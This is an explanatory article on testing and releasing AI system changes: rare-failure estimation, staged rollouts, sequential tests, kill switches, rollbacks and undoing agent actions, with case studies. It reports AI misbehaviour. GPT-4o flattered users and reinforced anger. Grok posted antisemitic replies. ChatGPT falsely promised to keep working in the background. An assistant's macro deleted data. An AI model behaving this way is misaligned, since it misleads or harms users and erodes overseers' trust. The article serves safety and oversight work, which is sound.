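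Mistakes by human labellers can cause the same problem. In one of Berrada and colleagues' experiments, active testing did worse than random choice on a set of film reviews. They inspected the 45 examples on which the tested model had done worst and found that 75% were mislabelled. Both models had presumably agreed on the right answer, so these examples were unlikely to be selected and carried a large weight when they were. Removing these 45 reduced the problem, and removing the worst 136, about two-thirds of which were mislabelled, solved it. A company can't remove live conversations so easily, but it can have a second person check any label that carries a very large weight.

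Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, work out how good a judge has to be when both the sampling and the correction use model predictions. If the judge's scores vary about as much as the true ones, giving the judge-based correction full weight reduces the variance only when its correlation with the human-based estimate exceeds 0.5. At half weight, a correlation above 0.25 is enough, so half weight is the safer choice for a new judge. Their experiments used images and tables of numbers, so the size of the gain for conversations remains uncertain.

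### Finding failures that nobody has defined

Reviewers and judges mostly find the kinds of failure they are looking for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), from OpenAI, describes a search that starts from users' reactions instead. Reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it and picked out those in which the user's mood worsened. The models then examined whether ChatGPT had caused the change, and grouped the problems by theme. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave.

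In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and the macro deleted entire rows without a backup. The request had been ambiguous, so the mistake was apparent only when the user reported the loss. In another, ChatGPT promised to keep working in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. A support company might not think to put either failure on a checklist.

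Doubling the odds of finding a violation helps with discovery but is not enough to estimate how common violations are. If the mood worsened in 5% of conversations, that group would contain only about 10% of the violations, so the company would still need a random sample of the rest to estimate a rate. Support customers may also be upset about a lost parcel before the assistant replies, which would weaken the signal. The method also needs a capable judge. On a test set graded by human experts, GPT-5 detected problems more accurately than OpenAI's older o3 model, which did better than o1. Sheahan concludes that even o1, released about a year earlier, was not good enough for this work.

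A small sample can give a good estimate of the average failure rate while missing many of the requests that can produce unsafe answers. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety-test prompts through two small models, first 5 times each and then 150 times. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers was almost identical in both rounds, at 7.50% and 7.54%. But 16% of the prompts with no failure in the first round produced at least one in the second, compared with 3.8% for Gemma 3n E4B. Once a team knows of some failures, it can look for more among similar requests.

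They then trained a classifier on the first round to rank the apparently safe prompts. The top 10% contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's. For Qwen, choosing the prompts most similar to known failures did nearly as well. Some of the hidden failures may be false alarms, because one flagged answer out of 150 was enough for a prompt to count as a failure. The judge also agreed with a human on only 80% of the 200 answers compared.

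### Estimating very rare failures

A random sample of 1,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 100,000. If reviewers find none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the true rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating such a rate to within about a tenth of its value takes 10 million runs. The support assistant would need 50 days to handle that many conversations, and reviewers would have to check them all.

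In importance sampling, the tester draws cases from a distribution q in which failures are more common than in the real distribution p, then weights each failure by p/q to correct for the difference. This follows the same principle as inverse-probability weighting, except that the tester generates new cases instead of choosing among recorded ones.

One way to measure rare failures with fewer runs is to choose inputs that are more likely to cause them. Kim and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and found that failures clustered on a few values. In one template, 82% of the failures of the open model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Their method starts with random values, identifies those that appear in failures, and samples them more often in the next round. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same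 precision, but only 3.7 times fewer in one less favourable setting. It also distinguished two models that both scored above 99.9% on a template, with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

A company could apply this method to refund requests with varying amounts, dates and currencies, without access to the model's internals. However, it would only measure the failure rate on those templates. The company would need to know how often customers send each kind of request to convert that into a rate for live traffic. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and template in which failures were too rare to observe, so the method is untested on the most reliable combinations.

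The alternative is to change the model, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activity to make bad answers more likely, then weighted each bad answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method worked for flattery and invented facts as well as for harmful requests. But rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not apply when a customer words the same request differently.

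This kind of reweighting can also give very inaccurate estimates if the altered model fails in different ways from the real one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) tested two versions of reweighting on a coding task with a true failure rate of about 1.2 in 10,000, and both gave estimates more than 60 times too low. The paper's own method, ALE, compares a model before and after safety training and reverses the effect of the training until failures are common. It then measures how quickly the failure rate changes at that point and extrapolates back to the real model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs per measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000. On the harder tasks, the worst estimates were five times too high and eight times too low. All the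 tests used short pieces of code and versions of one model with 8 billion parameters.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also extrapolate from a less safe variant. They report the 30× saving for a model with 4 billion parameters.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a more modest method that needs no second model. It generates many answers side by side, pauses at intervals, copies the unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure and drops some of the others. Weights correct for the copying. When failures occurred at a rate of 1.2 in 100,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but with a poor signal for choosing what to copy, it was less efficient. The samples remain usable if the definition of a failure widens, which would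 suit a company that keeps revising its refund policy.

A company that rents its model through a programming interface usually can't alter the model or see its full probabilities, so it is largely limited to changing the inputs. All these estimates depend on prompts someone selected. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* examines forecasts that extrapolate from a test set to a full release. These forecasts are typically too high, which is the safer error, but they can be too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of request that often causes failures. For the support assistant, that might be a question in a language nobody thought to test. The company can guard against such gaps by choosing some of the conversations it reviews entirely at random.

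## Limiting harm during a test by releasing in stages

If the support assistant's new system prompt is worse than the old one, the expected cost of testing it, counted in complaints, is

extra complaints = conversations per day × share of traffic × days × excess complaint rate

The company doesn't know the excess rate before the test, but it controls the share and, to some extent, the number of days. A staged rollout limits the harm by keeping the share small at first.

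### What a small share prevents

Reducing the share also lengthens the test. If the new prompt gets a share s of the traffic, the sample-size rule requires about 8σ²/(δ²(1 − s)) conversations in its arm to detect a rise of δ. Each of those conversations adds δ complaints on average, so

extra complaints before detection ≈ 8σ²/(δ(1 − s))

This is why cutting the share fiftyfold, from an equal split to 1%, only halves the harm. The effect δ is in the denominator, so a small fault causes more complaints before the company detects it than a large one does.

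Starting with a small share of traffic reduces harm far more when something other than the sample size determines how long a fault lasts. Suppose the new prompt doubles complaints to 4%. At 1% of traffic, the company would get about 80 complaints on the first day instead of the expected 40. Chance typically changes the count by only about six, so anyone who checks that evening will see the fault. In the last row of the table, the new prompt makes the assistant promise refunds that the company won't pay in 0.5% of conversations, and nobody complains until they have waited ten days for the money.

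| Fault in the new prompt | Harm if 1% of traffic gets it | Harm if 50% gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints rise to 2.1%, and an A/B test detects it | 158 extra complaints over 79 days | 314 extra complaints over 3 days |
| Complaints double, and somebody notices at the end of the first day | 40 extra complaints | 2,000 extra complaints |
| False refund promises, unnoticed for ten days | 100 false promises | 5,000 false promises |

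Testing cautiously does harm if the new prompt is better, because it delays the improvement. If the prompt would lower complaints from 2.0% to 1.9%, the 79-day test at 1% withholds it from nearly everybody and results in about 15,600 avoidable complaints, compared with 314 for the equal split. A company that thinks a small improvement is about as likely as a small deterioration should therefore test at 1% only long enough to rule out serious faults, then move quickly to an equal split.

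### From staff to all customers

A plan for the new prompt might look like this:

| Stage | What the company measures | What moves it to the next stage | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff put 300 awkward past cases to the new prompt | Errors against the refund and privacy policies | No serious error | A false promise, or disclosure of another customer's data |
| 1,000 customers volunteer to try it | Their comments, and whether their problem is still solved two weeks later | No serious problem in either | A serious error that the staff missed |
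| Shadow test on copies of 10,000 live requests | Delay, cost, cut-off answers, missing warnings | Results no worse than the old prompt's | More missing warnings, or a delay that customers would notice |
| Canary at 1% of traffic for three days | Complaints, failed tool calls, requests for a human | No alarm | An alarm, or one confirmed disclosure of private data |
| 10% of traffic, then 50% for at least a week, then all of it | The same, plus repeat contacts and unpaid refund promises | Results that rule out a rise in complaints of more than 0.1 points | A clear deterioration in any of these |

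The first two groups are small and unlike the average customer. Staff know how the product is supposed to work, and volunteers tend to be enthusiasts. But they can explain what bothers them about an answer, which a complaint rate doesn't show. The shadow test doesn't expose customers to the new prompt, so the company can run it at the same time as the staff trial.

For entirely new features, Microsoft adds an earlier step called a dark mode experiment. The product loads the feature's components on users' devices or pages, without showing users anything, to check speed and reliability. Microsoft recommends measuring, among other things, the time until the first word of an answer appears, the number of answers cut off at the length limit, and how often the model's servers reject a request because they are overloaded. The risk of overload is a good reason to have several steps between 1% and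 100%, since a canary uses too little capacity to cause an overload.

Most of the measures in the table are guardrail metrics. The company will stop the test if they get worse, but it isn't trying to improve them. If it tests 20 independent guardrails at 5% significance, a harmless prompt has a 64% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the guardrails, which gives each a 0.25% chance of a false alarm but makes real harm slower to detect. Disclosing a customer's address needs no significance test, because one confirmed case is enough reason to stop.

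Passing the canary is weak evidence that the new prompt is safe. Three days at 1% of traffic yield 6,000 conversations, and if 2.0% draw a complaint, the margin of error is about 0.35 percentage points. The true rate could be 2.35%, which would mean 700 extra complaints a day after a full release. The next stage should therefore be 10%, where the same increase would cause 70 extra complaints a day and a few days' data would reveal it.

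Some staged releases follow a fixed schedule regardless of the results. Apple's App Store, for example, lets developers spread an update over seven days. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose setting the size of each stage based on the results so far and a limit on total harm. They measure a stage's harm by adding up, for everyone who got the new version, the difference between their outcome and the outcome they would have had with the old one. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so the method estimates it from the customers who kept the old version. The company chooses the limit and a small acceptable probability of exceeding it, then divides that probability among the stages. At each stage, the method releases the new version to as many people as it can without exceeding that stage's share of the risk, up to half the traffic.

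Suppose the company will tolerate 500 extra complaints and a 5% chance of exceeding that number. Divided equally among four stages, that allows a risk of about 1.3% at each. Before it has any data, the company has to guess how bad the prompt could be. If the worst plausible case is 10 extra complaints per 100 conversations, the first stage can include 5,000 conversations. If the complaint rate in those is the usual 2.0%, it becomes implausible that the prompt raises the rate by more than about 0.44 percentage points. The second stage can then include another 100,000 conversations, or half a day's traffic, which takes the test from a small canary to an equal split after one good result.

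The budget limits the total harm, but it doesn't show whether the test is still worth running. If 3% of the first 5,000 conversations drew complaints, the new prompt would almost certainly be worse, yet by the same calculation the budget would still allow about 26,000 more conversations. The company also needs a rule for stopping the test when the evidence of harm is strong. In addition, the budget covers only harm that the company measures before the next stage begins, so false refund promises that surface after ten days would not be counted in time.

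### Checking the results repeatedly

Engineers running a canary want to check it every hour and stop at the first sign of harm. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for this, because each check of the accumulating data is another chance for a false alarm. At 5% significance, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 25% with twenty, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

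A sequential test keeps the chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit however often the engineers check the results. One simple version keeps a score that starts at 1. To detect a doubling of the complaint rate from 2% to 4%, the company multiplies the score by 4/2 after each conversation that draws a complaint and by 96/98 after each one that doesn't. If the new prompt leaves the rate at 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 96/98 = 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays at fair odds and can't borrow. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The company can therefore update the score after every conversation and stop the test if the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

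If the prompt doubles complaints, the score reaches 20 after roughly 400 conversations on average. At 1% of traffic, that takes about five hours if customers complain promptly, and the prompt causes about eight extra complaints in that time. This test would almost never detect a rise in the complaint rate to 2.1%, because at that rate the score tends to fall. The company has to rely on the A/B test to detect such small effects.

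The score also assumes that the old prompt's complaint rate is a steady 2%. On a public holiday, complaints might rise to 3% under both prompts and set off a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a sequential test for canaries that compares counts of events between arms and allows their rate to vary over time. If the new prompt gets 1% of traffic and has no effect, about 1% of all complaints should come from its customers, even on holidays, so a larger share is evidence of harm.

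Netflix adopted sequential tests for its canaries because its developers kept repeating tests designed to be used once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the method, which compares the whole distribution of a measure in the two arms instead of the average. One such measure is the delay between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. A change could leave the average delay the same but make a few viewers wait much longer, and those viewers are the most likely to give up.

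For every possible delay, the method estimates the share of viewers in each arm who waited no longer than that, and puts a band of uncertainty around the estimates. For n observations and a false-alarm probability α, the band extends this far on either side:

- for a single look: √(log(2/α) / 2n)
- for unlimited looks: 0.85 × √((log log(en) + 0.8 log(1612/α)) / n)

The test stops with an alarm as soon as the two bands separate anywhere in the harmful direction. It stops with a pass once the bands are narrow enough to exclude any difference larger than a tolerance the developer has chosen. Without this second rule, the test of a harmless release might never end. With α at 5% and a few thousand observations, a band that allows repeated looks is about twice as wide as one that allows a single look, so detecting the same difference takes about four times as many observations as a single well-timed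 look. But nobody has to guess when to look, and large faults show up after far fewer observations.

In one Netflix canary, the test took about 65 seconds to detect longer delays. The median delay had risen by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test took 11 seconds to detect the drop in successful starts. Lindon and colleagues say the earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

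These speeds depend on Netflix's heavy traffic. After three days of the support assistant's canary, the band around the new prompt's results would still extend nearly 4 percentage points either way, which is more than the complaint rate itself. The method would work reasonably well for detecting a large change in response time, but a test designed for counts would be better for complaints.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

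Sequential testing would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update that flattered ChatGPT's users, because the people in its small A/B test seemed to like it.

The update combined several changes, including better use of users' feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

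The candidate then went through the company's usual review. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they had little bearing on a model that agreed too readily with ordinary ones. Expert testers talked with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some reported a vague unease, and there were worries about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. Finally, the A/B test recorded thumbs up and down, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

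OpenAI released the new model because its metrics were good, although some testers were uneasy about it. The company began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Besides flattering people, the model fuelled their anger and reinforced negative emotions. After watching usage and feedback over the weekend, OpenAI decided to withdraw it.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Holding the release at 1% over that weekend would have exposed at most about 5 million of them. A slower rollout would therefore have greatly reduced the harm, but it might not have revealed the fault. The candidate had already passed a first stage, the small A/B test. Testing it on more users for more days would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model. The test was also unlikely to catch errors introduced by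 the training, since both relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. That seems right for this launch, but it's hard to turn into a general rule because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they have doubts about every update, blocking each one would stop all releases. A vague doubt does justify a short delay to find its cause. In this case, testing the model on a few hundred conversations in which users proposed bad ideas might well have exposed the problem before anyone outside the company saw the model.

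Afterwards, OpenAI said that problems with personality, reliability, deception and invented facts could now block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The company added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. For some releases it planned an "alpha" phase, in which users who opt in try the model early and give feedback. It also concluded that no launch is really small, and promised to describe the known limitations of even minor updates.

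The alpha phase is the change most relevant to staged release, but it may help less than it appears to. Volunteers can describe problems that a thumbs-down would not reveal, but those who enjoy flattery may not report it. The phase is more useful if the company asks volunteers about specific faults or has someone else read their conversations.

### Harms that a short test on approval misses

User approval is a poor guide to harm when people like answers that harm them. A user who wants to quit a job on impulse may give a thumbs up to an answer that encourages it. In the support example, a customer may prefer a short answer that leaves out the fee for closing an account early. These sincere ratings would count in the new version's favour.

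Other harms appear only after the test has ended. The customer learns of the fee when the next bill arrives, and a person may come to depend on a chatbot over months. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. After a week-long A/B test, the company can still detect some delayed harm by comparing, for example, the two groups' repeat contacts and disputed charges a month later. But it has to keep one group on the old version for that month, which delays the full release.

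OpenAI said it would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Microsoft recommends measuring whether users keep coming back, to detect enthusiasm that fades once a feature is no longer new. Both measures are better than a thumbs up on the first day, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, so neither would reliably have detected this fault.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If an update pleases 99.9% of users and makes a crisis worse for the other 0.1%, its approval rating will probably rise. At ChatGPT's scale in April 2025, 0.1% was 500,000 people a week. Some of those harmed may never use the product, such as a relative who becomes the target of anger that the chatbot encouraged in a user. To find such cases, somebody has to read conversations and judge them against a written standard. Microsoft adds that few people click thumbs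 up or down and that those who do are not representative of all users, so approval ratings may not measure approval well either.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a medical AI in stages that depend on professional judgment instead of users' approval. Nolla Health's app prescribes acne treatments to adults for a subscription that starts at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages:

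- For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews and approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- In the third stage, physicians review a sample each week until the pilot ends in October 2027.

The pilot also limits the harm an error could do. The AI chooses from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the safety measures in its proposal and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. The agreement also states that Utah isn't endorsing the product.

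If physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3%, by the rule of three. The next table gives the chance that they find no errors in the first stage for several true error rates.

| True error rate | Chance that 100 cases contain no error | Errors per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | 500 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 10 |

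A hundred cases are therefore enough to identify an AI that is often wrong, but not to tell a fairly safe one from a very safe one. Another 500 clean cases would lower the bound to 0.5%. Even that would be high for a drug with dangerous side effects, though it may be acceptable for a skin cream.

Physicians will probably dispute some prescriptions in the first stage. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At 96% agreement, physicians would dispute about four of the first 100 prescriptions. Some disputes may be over two reasonable treatments, so the company and the state need to decide beforehand which disagreements count as errors. Physicians may also miss errors, because seeing the AI's choice first can lead them to approve a prescription they would not have written. They also cannot tell from a photograph and a questionnaire that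 a patient will have a bad reaction two weeks later.

The stages differ mainly in how long an error can last. In the first, the physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, the patient may use the wrong cream for about a day. In the third, the error may last a week if the prescription is in the sample; otherwise, it may go unnoticed forever.

In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which physicians review a random sample of about 10%. Checking each class separately prevents a good record on blood-pressure pills from hiding errors with antidepressants. But even if all 250 renewals in a class are correct, its error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Once sampling begins, if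 one renewal in 1,000 is wrong, 10,000 renewals will contain about ten errors, and physicians reviewing 10% of renewals will on average see only one of them.

Professionals can disagree about whether such safeguards are enough. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, although physicians were still overseeing the AI's decisions. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy relays the state's summary of Doctronic's case reports, which graded the incidents from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Those grades suggest that the early stage caught errors while they could do little damage, but they don't give an error rate without the number of renewals they cover.

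The support company could use the first Utah stage for only the decisions that matter most. Having an employee approve every answer would cancel most of the assistant's speed advantage, but the company could let the assistant answer freely with the new prompt and hold only refunds for approval. If refunds come up in 5% of conversations, a 1% canary would produce about 100 a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take one employee about five hours a day. The employee could stop a wrong payment, though the customer might already have read the assistant's promise of a refund.

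## Stopping a test and undoing its effects

On the third day of the canary, a reviewer at the support company discovers that the new prompt makes the assistant promise refunds the company won't pay. The company can turn the new prompt off so that no more customers get it. It can also roll the whole system back to an earlier known version, including anything else that changed along with the prompt. And it has to repair what the assistant has already done, such as the false promises and the notes it saved in its memory. Turning a feature off can take seconds, rolling back a model can take a day, and repair can take weeks and is sometimes impossible.

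### How a kill switch works

A kill switch is a setting that the software reads while handling a request. When a customer's message arrives, the server adds the new prompt if it is turned on and the old one otherwise. Both prompts are already on the server, so turning the new one off needs no software release. Servers usually keep a local copy of the setting and refresh it every few seconds, because checking a central service for every message would add a delay. With a ten-second refresh and the new prompt on all traffic, about 23 more conversations would start before the switch took effect.

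The company has to decide how to handle conversations already under way. If the server reads the setting only at the start of a conversation, open conversations keep the faulty prompt until they end. If it reads the setting for every message, open conversations switch back to the old prompt, but the transcript already contains a false promise, and the model may well repeat it. If the fault is serious, the company could pass open conversations to its staff.

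The switch also needs a safe fallback. The new prompt can be replaced by the old one, but a feature with no predecessor, such as automatic refunds, may have to fall back on human staff, and there must be enough of them. Finally, the switch has to work while the system it controls is failing, so it shouldn't depend on the assistant or on a login page that goes down with it.

### Switches in three outages

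During Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025, engineers had an off switch, but it could only limit the damage. Every request to Google Cloud passes through a policy check. On May 29, Google added a new check on usage quotas and released the code region by region. The staged release didn't reveal the fault because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. When a change of that kind was made with some fields left blank, it reached every region within seconds and crashed the checking software worldwide.

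Google's report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), says engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. A "red button" for turning off the new check was ready after about 25 minutes and had reached all regions after 40. But the change had no feature flag. With one, Google would have turned the check on for its own projects first and then region by region, and it believes it would have caught the fault in staging. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) finds it puzzling that the change had a red button but no feature flag, citing experience of companies building red buttons on top of feature flags.

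Turning off the check didn't immediately end the outage. In one of the largest regions, the restarting servers all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's status page was down too, which delayed the first public notice by about an hour. Google promised to put every change to critical software behind a flag that is off by default, to copy global data in stages, and to make servers wait a random, increasing time before each retry.

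Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, seems to have had no quick way to turn off the part of its system that failed on November 18, 2025. One of its machine-learning models scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model uses a file that lists the traits, or features, it scores, and Cloudflare sends a new version to all its machines every few minutes. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates, increasing it from about 60 features to more than the 200 allowed by the software that handles customers' traffic, which then crashed.

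Cloudflare (2025) dates the first failures to 11:20 UTC. Only part of the database had the change at first, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack. They eventually stopped the bad files, restored an earlier one and had most traffic flowing by 14:30, but some services weren't back to normal until 17:06. A later Cloudflare post puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't fit this timeline.

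The fallback was also unsafe. Cloudflare's older software didn't crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away real people. The controls also depended on the failing network. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down.

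Cloudflare's promised remedies included more global kill switches. On December 5, 2025, an existing one caused another outage. Engineers used it to disable an internal testing tool that customers' traffic didn't need. They had used the switch many times, but never on this type of rule, and a years-old bug made the software look for a result that the disabled rule had not produced. The change spread worldwide in seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it affected customers with about 28% of the company's web traffic for 25 minutes, until engineers reversed it. A company should therefore test its kill switch on every kind of change it may have to stop, starting with a small share of traffic.

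Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the finished repairs. Most configuration changes now spread gradually, with automatic rollback. Software that receives an unreadable file keeps using the last good one. Staff have backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in an April 2026 drill.

If no good file is available, the bot detector now lets traffic through unscored. That would be the wrong choice for other parts of an AI system, such as a safety filter. In February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that supports all of Google's Gemini models, and customers got overload errors for up to 1 hour and 58 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026). Skipping the filter might have kept the service running, but users would have received unchecked answers.

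### Rolling back a model

OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update shows how much longer it takes to replace a model than to change its prompt. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, 2025, and says the fault was clear by Sunday. It changed the system prompt late that night and began a full rollback to the previous model on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours "to manage stability" and avoid new problems.

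The software adds the system prompt to each request, so a new version can take effect with the next request. A large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and has to be loaded into the servers' memory. To replace it on a server, the operator stops sending new conversations there, lets the current ones finish, loads the other model, checks it and sends traffic back. Suppose this takes 20 minutes and only one server in 50 can be out at a time without making users wait. Replacing the model everywhere would then take almost 17 hours. OpenAI hasn't published these details, but the example suggests why a careful rollback could take a day.

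According to OpenAI, the prompt change reduced much of the harm, but an instruction can't remove a tendency that the model learned in training. An operator can make a full rollback much faster by keeping the old model loaded on spare servers, but this leaves a lot of hardware idle. Going back is easier during an A/B test because the old model is still serving the other arm, which is another reason to pause at 50% before a full release.

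The support company's candidate is a prompt, so rolling it back should be as quick as switching to it. The rollback may still fail if, for example, the new prompt came with a memory format that the old version can't read. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing rollback as a full procedure that restores tool versions, feature flags and memory along with the earlier prompt.

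xAI had a quick way to stop its chatbot Grok in July 2025 but used it late. Around 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to surrounding code added a set of outdated instructions to the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. The bot then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, as described in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI's full statement, which the website *groks instructies* reposted, says that staff saw bad responses the next morning and disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. The switch was suitably narrow, since xAI's other Grok services kept running. Afterwards, xAI deleted the instructions and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

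Faults that produce error messages are much easier to notice than faults in what an AI system writes. Google's engineers were working on the June outage within 2 minutes, and an automated test at Cloudflare detected the November outage after 11 minutes. The Grok fault lasted overnight before anyone at xAI noticed it, and OpenAI took two days to recognise the GPT-4o fault. In the Grok and GPT-4o cases, earlier detection would have prevented more harm than a faster switch.

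### Automatic triggers

Software can turn a change off as soon as some measure crosses a threshold. A low threshold stops a harmful change sooner but also stops more harmless ones. Suppose the new prompt handles 1,000 conversations an hour, or 12% of traffic. Usually 2% of conversations draw a complaint, which would be about 20 an hour for the new prompt. The table compares four thresholds for hourly complaints, assuming that customers complain promptly.

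| Complaints in an hour that trigger the switch | False alarms if the prompt is harmless | Extra complaints before the switch, if the true rate is 4% | Extra complaints before the switch, if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | About four a day | 20 | 12 |
| 30 | One every two days | 21 | 19 |
| 35 | One a month | 25 | 50 |
| 40 | One every 2.6 years | 38 | 230 |

Raising the threshold from 30 to 35 makes false alarms about 15 times rarer. If the prompt doubles complaints, the higher threshold leads to only four extra complaints before the switch, but with a milder fault it leads to 31. The right choice depends on the fallback. A false alarm that returns customers to the old prompt wastes some of an engineer's time and delays the test, but one that sends 1,000 conversations an hour to human staff is far more expensive. Cloudflare lets each team choose its own limits, and some accept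 false alarms so that they can tolerate fewer errors.

Complaints about the false refund promises come too late for any threshold in the table to catch the problem in time. A trigger based on the assistant's behaviour would be better. If the assistant normally promises a refund in 3% of conversations and the share jumps to 6%, the company could stop the test within hours and then find out why.

### What a switch can't reverse

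Turning off the new prompt doesn't remove the false promises from customers' inboxes. Some customers may have acted on them, for example by buying a replacement and counting on the refund to pay for it. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the Grok account said xAI was working to remove the offensive posts, but deleting a post doesn't change what people have already read. A company also can't take back advice that a user has followed. It can only tell the people affected and offer compensation, so it needs to know who they are.

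An assistant that acts through tools can cause other lasting effects. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts such actions into five classes. The table adds an example of each for the support assistant.

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up a parcel | Act alone |
| Restorable | Editing an internal note after saving the earlier text | Act, then notify |
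| Compensable | Ordering a replacement that the company can cancel for a known fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Locking a customer's account | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Sending a customer's address to a stranger | Never act alone |

The last row would, if applied strictly, cover every answer the assistant sends, because the scheme treats any message deliberately sent to an outsider as irreversible. The policy is therefore practical only for selected tools, and a company has to control the risk of ordinary answers by limiting how many people receive them.

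Even a complete backup can be unsafe to restore. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and then somebody else changed it. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later change every time. A method that merged the two versions removed only the agent's edit when the changes were in separate paragraphs. When both changes were to the same line, it left the decision to a person.

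A fault can remain in the assistant's stored memory after a rollback. If the assistant noted during the test that a customer "is owed a refund", it will read the same note next week under the old prompt and may act on it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of stored information. It also warns that information from a deleted record can survive in material made from it, such as a summary.

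### Remedies and their price

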